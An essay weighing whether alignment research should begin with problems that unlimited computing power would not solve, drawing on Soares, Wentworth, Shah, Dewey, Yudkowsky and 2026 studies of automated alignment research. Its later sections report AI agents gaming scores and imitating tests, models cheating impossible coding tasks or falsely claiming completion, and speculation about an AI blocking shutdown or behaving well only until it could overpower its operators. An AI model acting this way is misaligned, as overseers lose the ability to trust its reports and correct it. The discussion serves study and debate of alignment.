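1. Ordinary AI progress will eventually deliver a practical version of anything that needs only more computing power.
2. Some alignment problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.
3. Those problems will therefore still be there when AI is very capable, and they are the hard part of alignment.
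4. Alignment research should start with them.

Assuming unlimited computing power can show that people do not yet know how to solve a problem. Ordinary progress may still help with that problem, because it brings data and ideas as well as faster computers. The assumption also does not show that the problem is the most dangerous one, or that researchers can solve it in time.

### The case for starting with principles

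In his essay for MIRI, Soares divided the open problems of AI into those people can solve in principle but not in practice, and those they cannot solve even in principle. He thought most of the field worked on the first kind. Such work makes AI more capable, but he considered it a lower priority for making capable AI safe.

Soares expected his test to lead to problems whose solutions would help with any future design, a claim he acknowledged was controversial. As evidence, he cited the history of probability theory. For hundreds of years, people who tried to reason exactly about uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov gave the theory a formal foundation. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but engineers use the theory to notice, for example, that a system can never learn something to which its prior gives zero probability. Soares also mentioned that the founders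 of Google DeepMind took Shane Legg's thesis, on how to maximize reward in principle, as one of four signs that the time was right to work on general AI.

These theories succeeded, but theory mattered less in some other cases in the history of AI. In the comments on the essay for MIRI, Soares and Cannell disagreed about expert systems, programs from the 1970s that reasoned from large collections of handwritten rules. Soares pointed out that their builders could have decided that only complicated rules of thumb would ever work, and would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a principled way to represent probabilities and causes. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks eventually replaced most of the rest.

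Cannell's account fits the later history of AI better, since engineers built computer vision and language systems largely by training networks they did not fully understand. But those engineers could fail thousands of times and try again. Soares wanted theory mainly for systems that people have to trust before they test them.

### When computing power and information are free

Wentworth reached a similar view by thinking about bottlenecks. In *Alignment as Translation*, he imagines that computing power and information both become free. Software would then have a perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules, and the new bottleneck would be the interface through which people tell it what they want. The model would predict every vibration in the air when someone says "cat", but nothing in it would connect the sound with the animal. Wentworth considers translating between human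 concepts and the model to be the central problem of alignment.

He compares the task to giving instructions in English to someone who speaks only Korean:

- People can translate by hand, as programmers do now, but this takes a lot of skilled work and leads to mistakes.
- They can give examples, as in machine learning. This is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know that they are in a language lesson. The algorithm that generalizes from the examples is itself a specification of how to translate, and it may not generalize as people would.
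- They can reward good translations, as in reinforcement learning. One group could translate into Korean and another back into English, and both would get paid if the result matched the original. But Wentworth has seen no good evidence that choosing what to reward is easier than saying what one wants.
- They can have an AI learn to translate. People would then have to translate only one sentence, "please learn this language". They would have to get it right without the AI's help, because the AI would not yet know what they wanted.

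The last method would make the problem much smaller, but more computing power would not supply the first sentence.

### An undo button and the other 5 percent

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah liked this account but doubted that translation was the central problem. He argued that if an AI misunderstands an instruction and starts doing something strange, people can switch it off. Wentworth answered that an AI could make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it, even if it was not pursuing a goal of its own. He compared this to a nuclear silo with a confusing control panel.

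Shah would then look for ways to make the AI act slowly and give it an undo button. This also requires some translation, but probably much less than explaining everything people want. Shah argued that slow, reversible action would eliminate about 95% of the problems and might therefore be the best thing to work on next.

Wentworth thought "slow" would have to mean slow enough for a person to double-check, which would make the AI too expensive to compete. Someone would also have to translate "reversible", and people might not press the button because they didn't understand what was happening. Above all, he expected most of the risk and economic value to lie in the remaining 5% of the problems, so solving the other 95% might produce less than 10% of the value, or even less than 1%.

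Shah agreed that rare cases usually matter most, but hoped to deal with them in rounds, where an AI that avoids 95% of the problems could help design one that avoids 99%, and so on. Wentworth thought the next round might reach only 96%, and the one after that 96.5%. An imperfect translation might also confuse "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" with "What should I say if I want to convey this?" The two questions would nearly always have the same answer, so the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Shah expected people to unplug a system that went wrong and try again, but admitted having no good argument that the rounds would succeed.

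Suppose an AI misunderstands one task in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Over a million tasks, the AI will make the mistake about 100 times. Shah's method may work well if people notice each mistake and can undo it, because they then have 100 cases to learn from, but it fails if even one of the mistakes is disastrous and irreversible.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how visible and reversible rare failures are. Assuming unlimited computing power does not settle it. Shah also recognized that an AI pursuing a goal might deliberately keep people from pressing the undo button, which raises the shutdown problem again.

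### Dewey's doubts about MIRI's agenda

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, agreed in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason, but doubted that better ones would help much. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Dewey's remark that the two theories are very close to MIRI's work but "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems". A complete theory might also require too much computation to use, and practical approximations might lose its good properties.

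Dewey gave MIRI's agenda about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if the agenda matured and researchers did little other work on alignment. Dewey lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, but still wanted someone to fund part of the work because few others would do it and Dewey considered a 10% chance of helping worthwhile.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because AI researchers already used its main ingredients, a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through a tree of actions. He considered the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better examples of useful theory. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision still causes security flaws.

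People who defend MIRI's agenda do not all expect the same thing from it. Rice and Manheim distinguish four claims:

- The research is useful to some extent, whether or not other research is more important.
- People have to become less confused about agents before they can align AI.
- They need a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up.
- They need a theory that predicts how any AI will behave, even one they did not design.

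Dewey's doubts apply most strongly to the demand for a precise theory. Christiano also suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, so such a theory may not exist. Becoming less confused is a more modest aim, but Rice and Manheim note that work on machine learning might achieve it too. They also report Dai's worry that the research could do harm if it made AI more capable sooner.

Limited time also weakens the argument that research should start with these problems because unlimited computing power would not solve them. A theory that arrives after the first very capable AI cannot influence that AI's design, even if the problems it addresses are real. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI moved away from this kind of theory because it had become more pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough.

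### Limits on computation as part of the problem

In the 1950s the AI pioneer John McCarthy recommended working out what programs could do in principle before making them practical. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, thought he was probably right about the field's early stages, but they suspected that programs that are ideal in principle may be poor starting points for practical ones. For example, a chess program that eventually finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

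Russell and Subramanian proposed a different ideal, bounded optimality. For a particular machine M, let L<sub>M</sub> be the set of programs it can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the value that program l achieves when M runs it in environment E. The best program for that machine is

l* = arg max<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, E)

This approach compares whole programs, including their computing time, instead of looking for the best action at each moment. In a game with a one-minute limit, a program that finds a good move in 50 seconds does better than one that needs an hour to find the perfect move. On this view, the limit on computation helps define the problem, so removing it may change which problem is being studied.

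Russell and Subramanian mention a case where limited agents do better than unlimited ones. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In the last round, neither can be punished later, so both betray. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round either, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can essentially cooperate. In the simplest case, a player with too little memory to count to 100 cannot save a betrayal for the last round. This does not contradict the relaxation argument, which gives extra computing power only to the person solving the problem. But it does mean that we can't study unlimited agents and assume that limited ones will behave the same way.

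Kaj Sotala made a related objection in the comments on Soares's essay for MIRI, arguing that assuming extra computing power may lead researchers to the wrong solutions, even if the extra power cannot make a problem harder. AIXI could replace all its ideas about the world with a single lowest-level model, so its designers would have to worry about how to find carbon atoms in that model. A machine with limited computing power would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when they were worth the time. It would need reliable links between its models to work at all, so Sotala expected ordinary AI research to provide those links.

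This is a good objection to treating every difficulty with AIXI as a difficulty with AI, and the evidence that trained networks share some concepts gives it modest support. It is less persuasive when applied to the difficulty of stating what people value, because bounded optimality also needs a measure of value. With an unlimited computer and an accurate simulation of the environment, a designer could run every program in L<sub>M</sub> and choose the one with the highest V, but would still have to decide what V should measure.

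### Learning values without writing them down

Many AI developers hope that a system can learn people's values from examples, ratings and ordinary text. Dewey found this more promising than MIRI's agenda. If a system learned to reason only in ways that people approve of, it could not reach a very harmful decision unless people would endorse each step leading to it.

Dewey relied partly on an argument by Christiano. Even someone with a vague understanding of people can tell that people don't want an AI to kill them. Christiano pictures good-enough behaviour as a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it will gradually move towards the centre.

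If this works, a learning method together with its data is an acceptable way to specify values without anyone writing them down. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a learner needs assumptions about people, but this does not rule out the approach, because a practical system's assumptions might be good enough.

How accurate a learned measure of value must be depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose the measure badly overrates 1% of plans. A system that considers ten plans at random has about a 10% chance of finding an overrated one. A system that considers 1,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because of its inflated score. A system that copies familiar behaviour may therefore tolerate larger errors in the measure than one that searches through every plan.

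In 2022, Yudkowsky gave another reason for caution. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment, because data can correct a false belief that leads to wrong predictions but not a wrong goal that leads to good behaviour in training. This is close to the original split, since more data and computing power would improve the AI's predictions but not necessarily its goal.

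The post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* divides the problem differently. It predicts that capabilities research will solve most of the problem of getting AI to understand goals at a below-human level, and says that translating those goals into the concepts of a mind more capable than ours is harder. This seems plausible. Today's language models usually understand what a person means by "diamond" or "honest", but we can't infer from this how a much more capable system would apply the words to situations that no person understands.

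### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's essays helped to establish unlimited computing power as a test, but in 2022 he attributed most of the danger to people not knowing which methods work and having to succeed the first time they operate an AI that could kill everyone. He did not claim that alignment was impossible in principle, and thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. He expected them to learn what works within a century if they had unlimited retries.

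Assuming unlimited computing power removes much of what Yudkowsky considers most dangerous, which is a serious problem for using the split to judge where the difficulty of alignment lies. With enough computing power and an accurate model of the world, researchers could test each design in simulation as often as they liked. They would still need a way to recognize a good result, but a mistake would no longer be fatal. A flaw that one failed test would expose may therefore look minor in theory but be disastrous in practice.

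To avoid having only one try, Cannell suggested starting with a population of 100 childlike AIs and developing the safest designs as the systems became more capable. But Yudkowsky expected some problems to appear only at dangerous levels of ability. An AI with no chance of overpowering its operators may never seriously consider doing so, in which case its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity.

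Soares could answer that people need theory most when they cannot rely on trial and error. This is a strong reason to study alignment in principle, but it also applies to questions about limited systems, such as whether behaviour learned in safe situations will carry over to dangerous ones. The split identifies gaps in people's understanding of goals and agents without ranking them by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

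### What recent AI progress can show

Experiments on real computers can sometimes show that a problem is solvable with unlimited computing power, because a larger computer could run any practical system that solves it. Failed experiments are harder to interpret, because the system may have lacked computing power, data, suitable training or a well-defined goal.

#### Mathematics with an exact goal

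With unlimited computing power, exhaustive search could find any proof of a given length. AI now finds many proofs without such a search, including computer-checked ones in the manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in 2026. This supports the first step of the inference, because a practical method can now do some of what exhaustive search could do only in principle. But people had already stated these goals exactly, and a proof checker could check the proofs, so this progress provides little evidence about goals that nobody can state.

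#### Alignment failures with a measure

Some parts of alignment can now be measured too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and built on one another's results.

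For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score of 1 the new method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve the result on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

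For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They envisage a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them.

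Anthropic describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Claude agents closed 97% of a measured gap between one model's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

These results suggest that alignment is several problems, and that ordinary progress can help with some of them. Once people have found a good way to measure a fault, AI can do much of the remaining work. The quality of the measure matters, though. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one test did not improve it on others. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test.

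#### Judging work without a measure

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers instead have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI.

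Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and training an AI to win approval on them will concentrate its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. An AI may also make mistakes people would not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being examined.

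Some errors are already common on hard tasks. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. More computing power would help with many difficult tasks, though not with impossible ones, so we cannot infer from these rates how often a much more powerful system would cheat in ordinary work.

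Even if every experiment is sound, someone has to combine the results into an estimate of how safe the next AI is. Suppose five experiments each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists in other fields can correct such mistakes later, whereas a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before anyone notices the error.
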